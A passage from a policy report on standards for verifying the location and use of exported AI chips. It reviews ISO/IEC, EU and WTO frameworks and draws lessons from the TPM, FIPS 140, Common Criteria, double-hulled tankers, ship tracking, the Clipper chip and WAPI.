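DMTF and the Trusted Computing Group both have experience with the route to JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025) lists DMTF as approved until February 2030 and the Trusted Computing Group until September 2025. If JTC 1 carries DMTF's status over to the new process, DMTF could propose a specification without applying for approval again.

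JTC 1 also has its own standard for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in many computers. A new edition was registered as a draft on 21 July 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1*). In December 2020, ISO/IEC opened a vote on a related project that set requirements for virtual roots of trust (ISO/IEC, 2020). These are relevant to cloud companies, whose customers usually rent a virtual machine instead of a whole physical server.

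### What is missing for location and use?

In April 2025 the IETF published the Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed statements about a device. The format includes fields for latitude, longitude and accuracy. A chip could use it to sign a statement that it is in Kuala Lumpur, but the format doesn't establish whether the statement is true.

In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a demonstration of "trusted geolocation" for cloud computing, in which an administrator stored a location label in a server's security hardware. The cloud system could then refuse to run a customer's work on servers with the wrong label. This helps an honest company keep data in the right country, but a smuggler could leave the old label in place when moving the server.

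None of the four specifications in the table defines a timed exchange with landmark servers or a rule for inferring a country from the result. A standard would also need a test method. A laboratory might place chips at known distances from the landmarks, add delays, use faster connections than usual and record how often the system gave the wrong country. Without a common test, two companies could mean quite different things by "99% accurate".

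Somebody would also have to assign identifiers to the chips and landmark servers. When a standard depends on unique identifiers, ISO and IEC appoint a registration authority to issue them. They acknowledge that this gives the authority "a de facto monopoly". The authority can delegate work to national agencies, which might reassure governments that don't want a foreign body to hold records of their data centres. The standard can't name the authority, so a committee could finish the technical text before anyone had decided who would run the registry.

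Claims about how a chip was used need more basic definitions. The 2023 US executive order counted operations regardless of how many bits each number used, while BIS's measure, total processing performance, gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit numbers would double its count under the executive order but leave its BIS score almost unchanged. A standard for reporting the size of a training run would have to specify a counting method and define when one run ends and the next begins.

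Ruiloba Portilla describes proposals for "workload certificates", in which chips would sign statements that a particular model came from particular code and data. The IETF and DMTF formats could carry these statements, but he lists unsolved technical problems with producing reliable ones. A committee that standardised the certificate too early might settle its format before anyone knew what evidence it should contain.

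The published highlights of JTC 1's May 2026 meeting mention the metaverse, 3D printing and resource-efficient software, but not chip verification. The omission is weak evidence about work in its subcommittees, where many projects begin. JTC 1 also planned to survey its members that summer to find new subjects for standards.

### Who checks the chips?

Someone has to check that chips meet the standard, a step called conformity assessment. Under ISO and IEC's neutrality principle, the standard shouldn't specify who does this. A maker can test its own chips, a large buyer can test them before paying, or an independent laboratory can test them. The regulator or the buyer decides which kind of evidence to accept.

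Accreditation bodies check that independent testers are competent by examining laboratories, certifiers and inspectors against standards written for them, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. In the United States, NIST runs one accreditation programme and private organisations run others, while each EU country has a single national accreditation body. Accreditation bodies have agreements to recognise one another's work, so a laboratory in Japan doesn't need separate accreditation in every country where its customers sell.

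Data-centre companies also set up their own scheme in 2023, the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. Approved security firms review the firmware of data-centre equipment, and the project publishes short reports. Security firms could similarly check a chip's location firmware for flaws before a regulator relied on it.

#### Accredited export auditors

A certificate for a chip model shows that the design works as it should. Export enforcement officials also need to know whether the 1,000 chips sold to a particular data centre are still there, which requires an audit of the owner.

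BIS doesn't have enough staff to do this everywhere. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough. They suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, another IAPS report, by Aarne and Grunewald, sets out this idea in detail. As of September 2026, no such accreditation system existed.

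In Avellar and Grunewald's account, auditors could trace shipments through their paperwork, inspect data centres and check that exporters had properly investigated their customers. Before a visit, the data centre would send the auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its server racks. The auditor would then check a random sample of chips against the list.

The auditor would need better records than BIS has now. Export filings show the total number of chips a company has shipped to a customer, but not how many remain at a given site. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest expanding those rules and giving auditors secure access to the relevant export filings.

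The June text of the Chip Security Act would allow such a system, since it accepts periodic audits. Auditors would still need the data centre's permission to enter, probably through a clause in its purchase contract.

If data centres choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may also overlook missing chips to keep or win clients. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random, reinspecting some sites and withdrawing accreditation from auditors whose reports prove wrong. The reinspections would cost BIS far less than inspecting every site itself.

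### Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act cover AI chips?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

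AI chips sold in the EU probably fall within the Act's broad definition of a product. The Act requires manufacturers to protect products against unauthorised access and to deal with vulnerabilities, which could affect a chip's root of trust and its firmware updates. It imposes stricter assessment on certain "important" products, including microprocessors with security-related functions. Whether a data-centre GPU belongs in that group depends on what the law treats as its core function, so having a root of trust on the chip might not be enough.

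The Act doesn't require a chip to prove its location. Its standards could support a location check by making the keys and firmware harder to attack. They could also restrict one, because the Act requires manufacturers to limit the data a product processes to what it needs for its intended purpose. For example, Nvidia might have to explain why a chip in Frankfurt needs to send regular signals to a server in another country.

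### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security among those objectives. A regulation that serves a listed objective and follows an international standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

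Peru used this rule against the European Union in a dispute over sardine labeling. The EU allowed only one species to be called "sardines", while an international food standard also allowed others under names such as "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had failed to base its regulation on the standard.

The same rule could apply if India required imported AI chips to use an Indian location check when an international standard already existed. India would have to base its check on the standard or justify not doing so, perhaps by arguing that the standard gave foreign landmark operators too much control. The WTO has no list of approved standards bodies, but its committee on technical barriers to trade has set out six principles for developing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. ISO/IEC presents its procedures as a way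 to meet them.

The agreement has a much weaker connection to export controls. It defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document about a product's characteristics or related production methods. A rule that every chip must contain a location check might fit this definition, but a rule about who may buy the chip or an order to count the chips in a warehouse once a year would not. It is also unclear how far the agreement applies to requirements a country places only on its own exports, since its non-discrimination clause covers imported products.

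Export restrictions fall more naturally under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which broadly prohibits them but has a security exception. A government may take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States says each government can judge for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed and held that panels can review whether the circumstances exist.

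China filed a WTO complaint against US chip export controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that such security matters were not suitable for WTO dispute settlement. Even if a panel had ruled for China, the United States could have kept the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, because the Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

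## Which national or industry requirements spread to the rest of the world, and why?

Trade law would do little to make other countries require hardware verification for AI chips, so a common requirement would have to spread some other way. Four earlier requirements did spread: a security chip for personal computers, government tests for security products, double hulls for oil tankers and tracking transmitters for ships. These cases show why each requirement spread, how long it took and whether it did what its supporters wanted, but they can't show how often requirements spread, because all four did.

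### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component in most personal computers, is the closest technical parallel to a root of trust in an AI chip. It holds a secret key, stores hashes of the software that ran when the computer started, and can sign those hashes for a verifier. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a consortium that computer and chip companies founded in 2003, publishes the TPM specification. One of the TPM's designers recalls in the TCG's *Reflecting on the TPM* that the most important aim was to stop PC security from becoming proprietary.

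The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had 141 members by 2006 but could not make anyone buy the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, whereas the US Army could require its suppliers to include it. According to Nextgov's *Army to require built-in security* (2006), the Army wrote TPM 1.2 into a bulk purchase in March 2006, before it had published the technical guidelines that would require the chip in all its new computers. Microsoft's next operating system, Windows Vista, would use the TPM, and the Army didn't want to buy computers it would have to replace early.

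A year later, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement to the whole US military. Every part of the department had to buy servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices with a TPM "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a computer without a TPM when a version with one existed had to justify the choice in writing. This wording let the department start before every product had a TPM and gave manufacturers a reason to add one.

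JTC 1 published TPM 1.2 as an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2009, after these purchases. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC (2009), TCG prepared the document and JTC 1 adopted it under the PAS procedure, a fast route for consortium specifications. Trusted Computing Group (2009) predicted that this would help the market grow. That may be right, but the US military had made its decision two or three years earlier, without waiting for an international standard.

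#### How Windows carried it abroad

Military orders gave PC makers a reason to put TPMs in their business laptops, but Microsoft had influence over nearly all PC makers. Windows Vista came with BitLocker, a disk-encryption program that can keep its key in the TPM. The chip releases the key only if the hashes show that the computer started with the expected software. A thief who moves the disk to another machine can't read it, because the key stays in the TPM. Companies had a reason to want this protection regardless of their government's position on attestation.

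Microsoft was slow to make the chip compulsory. It planned to require the newer TPM 2.0 for Windows 8.1 certification from January 2015, but dropped the plan a few weeks before the deadline. From July 2016, it required TPM 2.0 in new models of Windows computers. Windows 11, released in October 2021, made the chip a condition of running the operating system. That was 18 years after the first TPMs reached the market and 12 years after the first ISO/IEC edition of the TPM standard.

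PC makers sell much the same models in most countries, so Microsoft's TPM requirement reached buyers in countries whose governments had never asked for a TPM. When JTC 1 approved TPM 2.0 in 2015, Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) predicted that the approval would encourage worldwide adoption. Microsoft's requirement a year later probably did more, because manufacturers could ignore a voluntary standard but very few could give up selling Windows computers.

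The falling cost of TPMs also helped the requirement spread. Early TPMs were separate chips that manufacturers soldered to the motherboard. Intel and AMD later put TPM functions into the firmware of their processors, so a PC maker could meet the requirement without buying another part. The requirement became easier to meet partly because Microsoft accepted this weaker version, which lacks the tamper-resistant packaging of a separate chip.

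#### Who stayed out

Apple shipped TPMs in its first Intel-based Macs in 2006 but never provided software to use them. It soon dropped the chip and later designed its own security processor, the Secure Enclave, which is not compatible with the TPM. Apple makes both the computer and the operating system, so neither TCG nor Microsoft had much influence over it. A cloud company that designs AI chips for its own data centres could similarly refuse a common interface without losing customers.

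Most phone makers also didn't adopt the TPM. In November 2013, President Obama's science and technology advisers recommended TPMs for all computers, including phones and tablets, but noted that hardly any smartphones, game consoles or industrial control systems had them. The TPM had become standard only in PCs, whose makers depended on Microsoft for software.

China developed a design separate from the TPM. One reason was that TPM 1.2 required SHA-1 for hashing and RSA for signatures, while China was promoting its own algorithms. Another was market access. Li and Liu (2015) explain in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* that products whose core function was encryption, including TPM chips, needed a certificate from China's cryptography regulator, and that foreign encryption products could not legally be sold or used there. ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*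 adds that foreign-owned companies reportedly could not get certificates even if incorporated in China.

China's alternative to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the Trusted Cryptography Module. The Chinese standard *GM/T 0012-2020* defines it as a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations and has protected storage, a definition that also fits a TPM. The two differ mainly in who chose the algorithms and who can certify the product.

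#### What China's vote changed

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) tried to involve Chinese companies in its specifications. In December 2009, it announced a forum for members in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan to define the region's requirements and contribute to the specifications (Trusted Computing Group, 2009). TPM 2.0, first published in 2014, let manufacturers choose from a range of algorithms, which according to Li and Liu included three Chinese ones: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

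China then supported the standard. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favour, including China, Russia and the United States. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which now host data centres that matter for AI chip exports, also voted yes. Germany and India are not on the list, though TCG does not say which countries abstained or voted against. TCG kept adapting the specification after the vote. Trusted Computing Group (2020) describes a draft that added SM2 encryption in response to comments during the ISO/IEC process and a proposal from members of the Greater China forum.

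A country can vote for an international standard and still keep out products that follow it. In November 2015, five months after TCG announced China's vote in favour, Li and Liu described China's ban on foreign encryption products. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that Beijing had since considerably liberalised the commercial use of cryptography, but China has kept its own standards. In July 2025, it announced a plan to revise its national specification for trusted computing on servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025).

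Letting countries choose their own algorithms made agreement on ISO/IEC 11889 easier, but it meant that two systems could both follow the standard and still be incompatible. A Chinese TPM could sign its measurements with SM2, for example, and a verifier that supported only RSA would be unable to check the signature. A common standard for AI chips could win votes in the same way, but it would have to require verifiers to support every permitted algorithm. Otherwise, a verifier in one country might be unable to check the signed reply from a chip in another.

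#### What the TPM achieved

Almost all new Windows PCs now have a TPM, which protects data on many lost and stolen laptops. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes a continuing requirement for TPMs in many US Defense Department devices and recommends version 2.0 or later.

The formal standard has lagged behind TCG's specification, so engineers who want the latest design have to follow TCG. TPM 2.0 is not backward compatible with TPM 1.2, and ISO/IEC kept the older edition available through 2025, ten years after its replacement, so that organisations could finish work based on it (ISO/IEC, 2009). TCG continued to revise its specification and published a new version in March 2025, while the ISO/IEC text stayed as it was in 2015. A draft of a new ISO/IEC edition appeared only in July 2026.

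The TPM has also been weaker against attackers with physical access to the computer. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky reported that he had extracted secrets from one TPM model after six months of work with a probe. In 2021 a security firm, the Dolos Group, read a laptop's disk-encryption key as it travelled from the TPM to the processor. Few laptop thieves would go to this much trouble, but a government that held 100,000 smuggled AI chips might consider six months of laboratory work worthwhile, especially if it could reuse the method on the rest of the chips.

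A more basic difference is whom the device serves. Disk encryption protects a computer's owner from thieves, so the owner wants it to work. A location check helps a government enforce its export controls, possibly against the owner. The software activist Richard Stallman has long called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it could make a computer disobey its owner. The TPM can sign a report for an outside verifier, but it became popular mainly through uses that the owner controls. Its success is good evidence that an industry can put a common root of trust in hundreds of millions of devices, but much weaker evidence that owners will accept one that reports on them.

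### FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria

A certificate can help a government buyer judge whether a security product, such as a TPM, is any good. Two sets of testing rules for these products have spread widely.

FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or programs that encrypt data and store keys. NIST issued the first version in January 1994. In 1995 NIST and Canada's signals-intelligence agency set up a programme in which accredited laboratories test modules and the two governments issue the certificates. Since 2002, US agencies have had no general power to waive the standard when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information.

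FIPS 140 spread beyond the federal government through purchasing. The Department of Defense memo that required TPMs also made FIPS 140-2 the minimum for encrypting data on laptops and removable storage. The contracts for the encryption software, potentially worth more than $79 million, were open to US state and local governments, and NATO joined the team that worked on them. A foreign company that wanted to sell to these buyers had to pay for FIPS 140 testing. It could then advertise the certificate to banks and hospitals anywhere.

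In 2006, 12 years after the first version of the American standard FIPS 140, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 19790, which was derived from FIPS 140-2. The US later adopted the international standard in turn. FIPS 140-3, which NIST approved in March 2019, refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for its main requirements. NIST still controls its own certificates and can set its own rules on some points, including which algorithms it accepts.

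Other countries also base their requirements on the international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. South Korea's programme uses it with its own list of approved algorithms. In 2015 Li and Liu listed a move to the standard as an open question for China, where the regulator did all the testing itself. China has since based its own requirements on the international text. A manufacturer may therefore have to test the same module several times, even if each country's requirements look alike.

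#### Recognising other countries' certificates

The Common Criteria were meant to reduce this duplication. They cover the security of computing products in general, including firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. During the 1980s and early 1990s, the US, Canada and a group of European countries each wrote their own criteria. They then merged these into a single set and published the first version in January 1996. ISO and IEC adopted the Common Criteria as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

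Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept one another's product security certificates, and more countries joined a broader arrangement in 2000. A firewall maker could have its product tested once in Germany and use the certificate to sell to the Australian government. Government purchasing made these certificates valuable. From July 2002, for example, US policy required agencies to choose evaluated products for national security systems.

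The arrangement originally covered the first four of seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is necessarily more secure. In September 2014 the members limited recognition to certificates up to level 2, unless the product met a profile that members had jointly written for that type of product. When there was no shared profile, the manufacturer had a lot of influence over what the laboratory tested, and a buyer in another country could not easily tell what the certificate was worth. A shared profile for firewalls, for example, means that every laboratory tests them against the same requirements.

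European countries continued to accept more of one another's certificates than the international recognition arrangement requires, and since February 2025 the EU has applied its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. China and Russia have national versions of ISO/IEC 15408 but have not joined the arrangement. More countries have therefore adopted the standard than accept each other's test results. If China and the United States used the same standard for AI chips but each accepted only its own laboratories' results, a chip's signed reply would be of little use in an agreement between them.

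The testing's effect is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws uncertified products would have had. It did miss a flaw that researchers found in 2017 in a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated weak keys, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. It was in TPMs and smart cards, including certified products, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A similar flaw in a certified AI chip could let a smuggler forge the chip's replies until the maker replaced the key.

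### Double-hulled tankers

Computing standards usually spread because companies find them useful or can't sell their products without them. In shipping, a treaty body can make a requirement binding on almost the whole world.

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, which became law on 18 August 1990. It required tankers ordered after 30 June 1990 to have a double hull if they were to carry oil in US waters. With a space between two hulls, a ship can sometimes hit a rock without spilling its cargo. The act phased out older single-hulled tankers, mostly between 1995 and 2010, but allowed some to operate until 2015, such as those that unloaded at deepwater ports.

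The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on new tankers trading with the US, including foreign ones, and the US was the world's largest oil importer. Suppose a Greek shipowner ordered a tanker in 1991 for voyages between the Persian Gulf and Europe. A double hull added something like 10 to 20% to the price. But a single hull would shut the ship out of the American trade for its whole life of about 25 years and make it harder to sell. The owner couldn't change the hull between voyages the way a chip's owner can load different firmware.

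The US also took the requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. On 6 March 1992, less than 19 months after the US act, the IMO amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The amendment required double hulls or an approved alternative on new tankers of at least 5,000 tonnes deadweight (a measure of how much a ship can carry) ordered on or after 6 July 1993.

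The amendment took effect quickly because of a procedure called tacit acceptance. An amendment of this kind enters into force on a set date unless a third of the treaty's members, or members with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments that do nothing count as agreeing. ISO and IEC have no comparable power.

#### The country that started it stayed out

The United States did not accept the IMO's double-hull rules because they allowed alternatives to a double hull. The best known was the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides but a single bottom. A horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks so that, if the bottom tears, the pressure of the seawater keeps most of the oil in. The IMO considered this design equivalent to a double hull, but US law required a double hull.

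The IMO's rule left room for a better design than the double hull, but the US required double hulls. A mid-deck tanker could not trade with the US, a large market, so owners had little reason to order one. If the US required a particular timing check for AI chips, chipmakers could likewise have little reason to use other methods, even if an international standard permitted them.

Replacing the existing fleet took much longer than agreeing on the rule. The IMO's original timetable let many single-hulled tankers sail for up to 30 years. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002, the EU pressed for earlier dates and banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports. The IMO then adopted a timetable that removed most remaining single-hulled tankers by 2010, about two decades after the US act, though some countries allowed extensions until 2015.

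Double hulls seem to have reduced spills. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimated from US accidents that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for tank barges. The worldwide decline in large spills is weaker evidence because it began before the requirement existed, and better navigation, stricter inspections and the heavier liability in the US act probably explain part of the later fall. According to the tanker owners' pollution federation ITOPF, there were about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s, about 9 in the 1980s and about 2 in the 2010s.

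### Ships that report their location

The IMO has also required ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while it is moving. This is much closer to what the Chip Security Act might require of chips. The designers of AIS wanted to help ships avoid collisions and coastal authorities manage traffic.

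The IMO adopted performance standards for AIS in 1998. In December 2000 it amended SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, to require AIS on passenger ships, on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on larger cargo ships that stay in domestic waters. Owners were to install it in stages between July 2002 and July 2008.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US wanted to know which ships were approaching its coast. It proposed an earlier deadline for ships to carry the automatic identification system (AIS), and in December 2002 a conference of SOLAS governments moved the last date for ships on international voyages from July 2007 to the end of 2004. Congress had passed its own AIS requirement for ships in US waters a few weeks earlier. Governments could agree quickly in large part because the equipment and the treaty rule already existed and only the dates had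 to change. If the IMO had needed to choose a technology first, the US might have imposed its own.

Warships don't have to use AIS, and most fishing boats are too small for the treaty's requirement to apply, though some governments set their own rules for these boats. A captain may also switch the system off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example in waters with pirates, so a missing signal alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

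#### Switching it off and faking it

AIS has worked well for its original purpose because crews usually want nearby ships to see them. Once satellites could pick up the signals far from land, governments and researchers also began using AIS to look for sanctions evasion and illegal fishing, where crews have the most reason to hide.

*Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of fishing vessels deliberately switching off AIS between 2017 and 2019, based on signal gaps that poor reception was unlikely to explain. These gaps hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. The method could only find ships that used AIS. *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared AIS with satellite images and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data,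 nor did 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Much of the missing activity was probably legal, since many of the ships were not required to broadcast and some signals never reached a receiver.

Ships can also fake their positions. AIS messages have no digital signature, and the position usually comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so anyone with the right equipment can broadcast a false position. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while live webcams showed it in port in Odesa, about 300 km away.

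Delay-based location verification would be harder to fool in this way, but it has the same weakness when someone switches the chip off. Evidence from ship tracking suggests that a location requirement can cover most honest users within a few years and still miss many of the people it was later meant to catch. Ship tracking became more useful against evaders when researchers could compare the reports with an independent source, such as satellite radar images.

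### How closely do AI chips resemble these cases?

The table compares the four cases on five factors that seem to have helped them spread. Requirements that failed to spread could have had some of these factors too, so the factors do not guarantee success.

| Factor | TPM | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria | Double hulls | Ship tracking | Checks on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Windows and large government buyers | Government buyers | Access to US waters | Access to ports | Nvidia's sales and US export licences |
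| Benefit to the user | Protects the owner's data | Helps buyers compare products | Smaller spills and access to US trade | Fewer collisions | Mainly easier access to chips |
| Cost | Low, then close to nothing in firmware | High for each product tested | Perhaps 10–20% of a new tanker's price | A few thousand dollars per ship | Low for timing, higher for inspections |
| Forum with authority | None; ISO/IEC standards are voluntary | None; members choose whose certificates to accept | IMO | IMO | None |
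| Ability to check compliance | Easy for Windows | Laboratories test each product | Easy during a port visit | Possible with radar and satellites | Difficult once chips are hidden |

In terms of market power, the case of AI chips is most like that of the TPM. Nvidia can set conditions for its customers much as Microsoft did for PC makers, and the US government can also threaten to refuse export licences. US power over tankers came from shipowners' need for access to American buyers. Shipowners could not replace the US market, but data centres might eventually find another chip supplier, so US influence over chips is strong now but less secure than its influence over tankers was in 1990.

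AI chips compare worst on benefit to users. A laptop owner wants to keep thieves out, and a ship's crew wants to avoid collisions, but a location check mainly helps the regulator. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines a location check with an integrity check, which gives customers a better reason to install the tool. Faster licences would help too, but only if BIS offered them.

Cost should not be much of an obstacle to a timing check. A landmark network would add very little to the price of each chip, which makes the check comparable to a firmware TPM or an AIS transmitter and far cheaper than a tanker's second hull. Regular inspections, or a tamper-resistant enclosure that could verify what a chip computes, would be more like the second hull. Even an expensive requirement can spread, but the double hull did so after a disaster and with binding law behind it.

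No organisation has the authority over AI chips that the IMO has over shipping. JTC 1 can publish a standard, as it did for the TPM and both sets of testing rules, but it can't require every country to apply it by a set date. A treaty could create a body that can, but governments would have to agree on the institution as well as the requirement, whereas the IMO already had decades of experience with shipping treaties when the US proposed double hulls. Until such a body exists, the Common Criteria arrangement is a more realistic model, in which a group of countries agrees to accept one another's results and leaves other countries out.

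Checking compliance is also harder for chips than for ships. A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its oil, and an inspector there can see whether it has two hulls. Radar can still detect a ship that switches off AIS. A smuggled chip can stay in one building for years without reconnecting to its maker or crossing another border, and a satellite can't tell one rack of servers from another. Smugglers would have the same reason as sanctions evaders to stop transmitting, but investigators would have fewer ways to find them.

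## Which proposed security standards were rejected or withdrawn, and why?

Some security standards have failed despite sponsors as powerful as those that helped the TPM, double hulls and ship tracking spread. In the 1990s the US government promoted a chip that encrypted phone calls while the government kept a copy of the keys, and almost nobody outside the government bought it. ISO/IEC members voted down China's security standard for wireless networks in 2006. NIST withdrew a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a weakness into it. ISO/IEC delegates later rejected two NSA ciphers, although nobody had broken them.

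### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device for encrypting phone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and designs American ones, hurriedly designed an alternative that became known as the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011), who worked for AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded the company to use the chip. The government announced it in April 1993.

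Two phones with Clipper chips agreed on a new key for each call. Each chip also sent a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. NIST and the Treasury Department would each hold half of the chip's unique key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves, decrypt the copy and use it to decrypt the call. This arrangement is called key escrow.

#### What the public said

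NIST proposed the design as a federal standard in July 1993 and received 320 comments, only two of them supportive (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the count is a poor measure of public opinion. But nearly all of the 22 industry organisations that commented, including several large computer companies, were also opposed.

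NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secrecy of the standard's encryption algorithm, Skipjack. NIST replied that the algorithm had to stay secret because anyone who knew it could build a device that used it without giving the government a key.

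Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose such a ban. The commenters had some reason to worry, because a classified FBI report from 1992, quoted by Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, had argued for prohibiting encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time.

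NIST approved the standard in February 1994 anyway. It expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

#### The flaw and the missing customers

The NSA lent Blaze a related device and agreed to let him publish his findings. In 1994 he showed that its safeguards were too weak to stop a user from using the strong encryption while preventing the police from recovering the key. *The New York Times* reported his findings on its front page.

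The flaw embarrassed the government but probably didn't end the policy, which continued for about three more years. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who were involved in or close to the debate, and none called the flaw decisive. Most put more weight on the technology industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse products whose keys the US government could obtain. Those customers had alternatives, since an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in June 1993, compared with 133 American ones.

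Opposition from other governments strengthened the industry's argument. France supported key escrow, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it, and the European Commission rejected it in October 1997. But nobody seems to have tested the argument. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that Turkey, for example, could have held the keys to products sold there. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, however, and some had reputations to defend.

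Few people wanted Clipper. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the escrow system, and its phone device cost more than $1,000. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed for economic reasons even without the flaw, because software could by then encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip.

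The Clipper proposal had failed by 1996, according to the EFF. That July, the administration proposed a version in which private companies would hold the keys, but it abandoned that version too by the end of the decade.

### WAPI

Early Wi-Fi networks had weak security. The IEEE, the US-based engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, finished a more secure replacement, 802.11i, in 2004. China had already developed its own, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), and in 2003 it ordered that wireless equipment sold in China use it.

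WAPI relied on an encryption algorithm that China had not published. To sell Wi-Fi equipment in China, a foreign company had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to Ellinger (2006). US officials objected, partly because American companies might have to share their designs with Chinese competitors. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

China then asked for a fast-track vote to make WAPI an international standard, but ISO moved the proposal to a slower procedure while 802.11i stayed on the fast track. In February 2005 the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Germany and accused ISO of favouring the IEEE (Mannion, 2005, *China walks out of wireless LAN security talks*). Later that year, ISO/IEC put both proposals to parallel fast-track ballots.

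When voting ended in early March 2006, WAPI had received 22% support and 802.11i had received 86%, according to documents that the trade publication EE Times obtained and InformationWeek reported. Countries could support both proposals, which is why the figures add up to more than 100%, but most still did not support WAPI.

#### Who broke the rules?

Chinese officials and companies said the vote was unfair. The group that developed WAPI accused the IEEE side of spreading false information during the ballot, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006). The group later asked ISO to investigate, saying it had 49 pieces of evidence. Softpedia's *China Accuses IEEE of Conspiracy Against WAPI* adds that the Chinese appeal alleged intimidation and threats. A Chinese telecommunications expert blamed the dominance of Intel, whose Wi-Fi chips already used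 the rival technology.

WAPI's critics also complained about the process. China had developed the standard behind closed doors, and it was incompatible with 802.11i, according to Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO*. Engineers outside China could not evaluate the algorithm because they had not seen it. A March 2006 message on the cryptography mailing list noted that China had since published it, but only in Chinese. When China proposed WAPI again in 2009, the IEEE also complained that one version of the proposal used IEEE's copyrighted text, which China denied.

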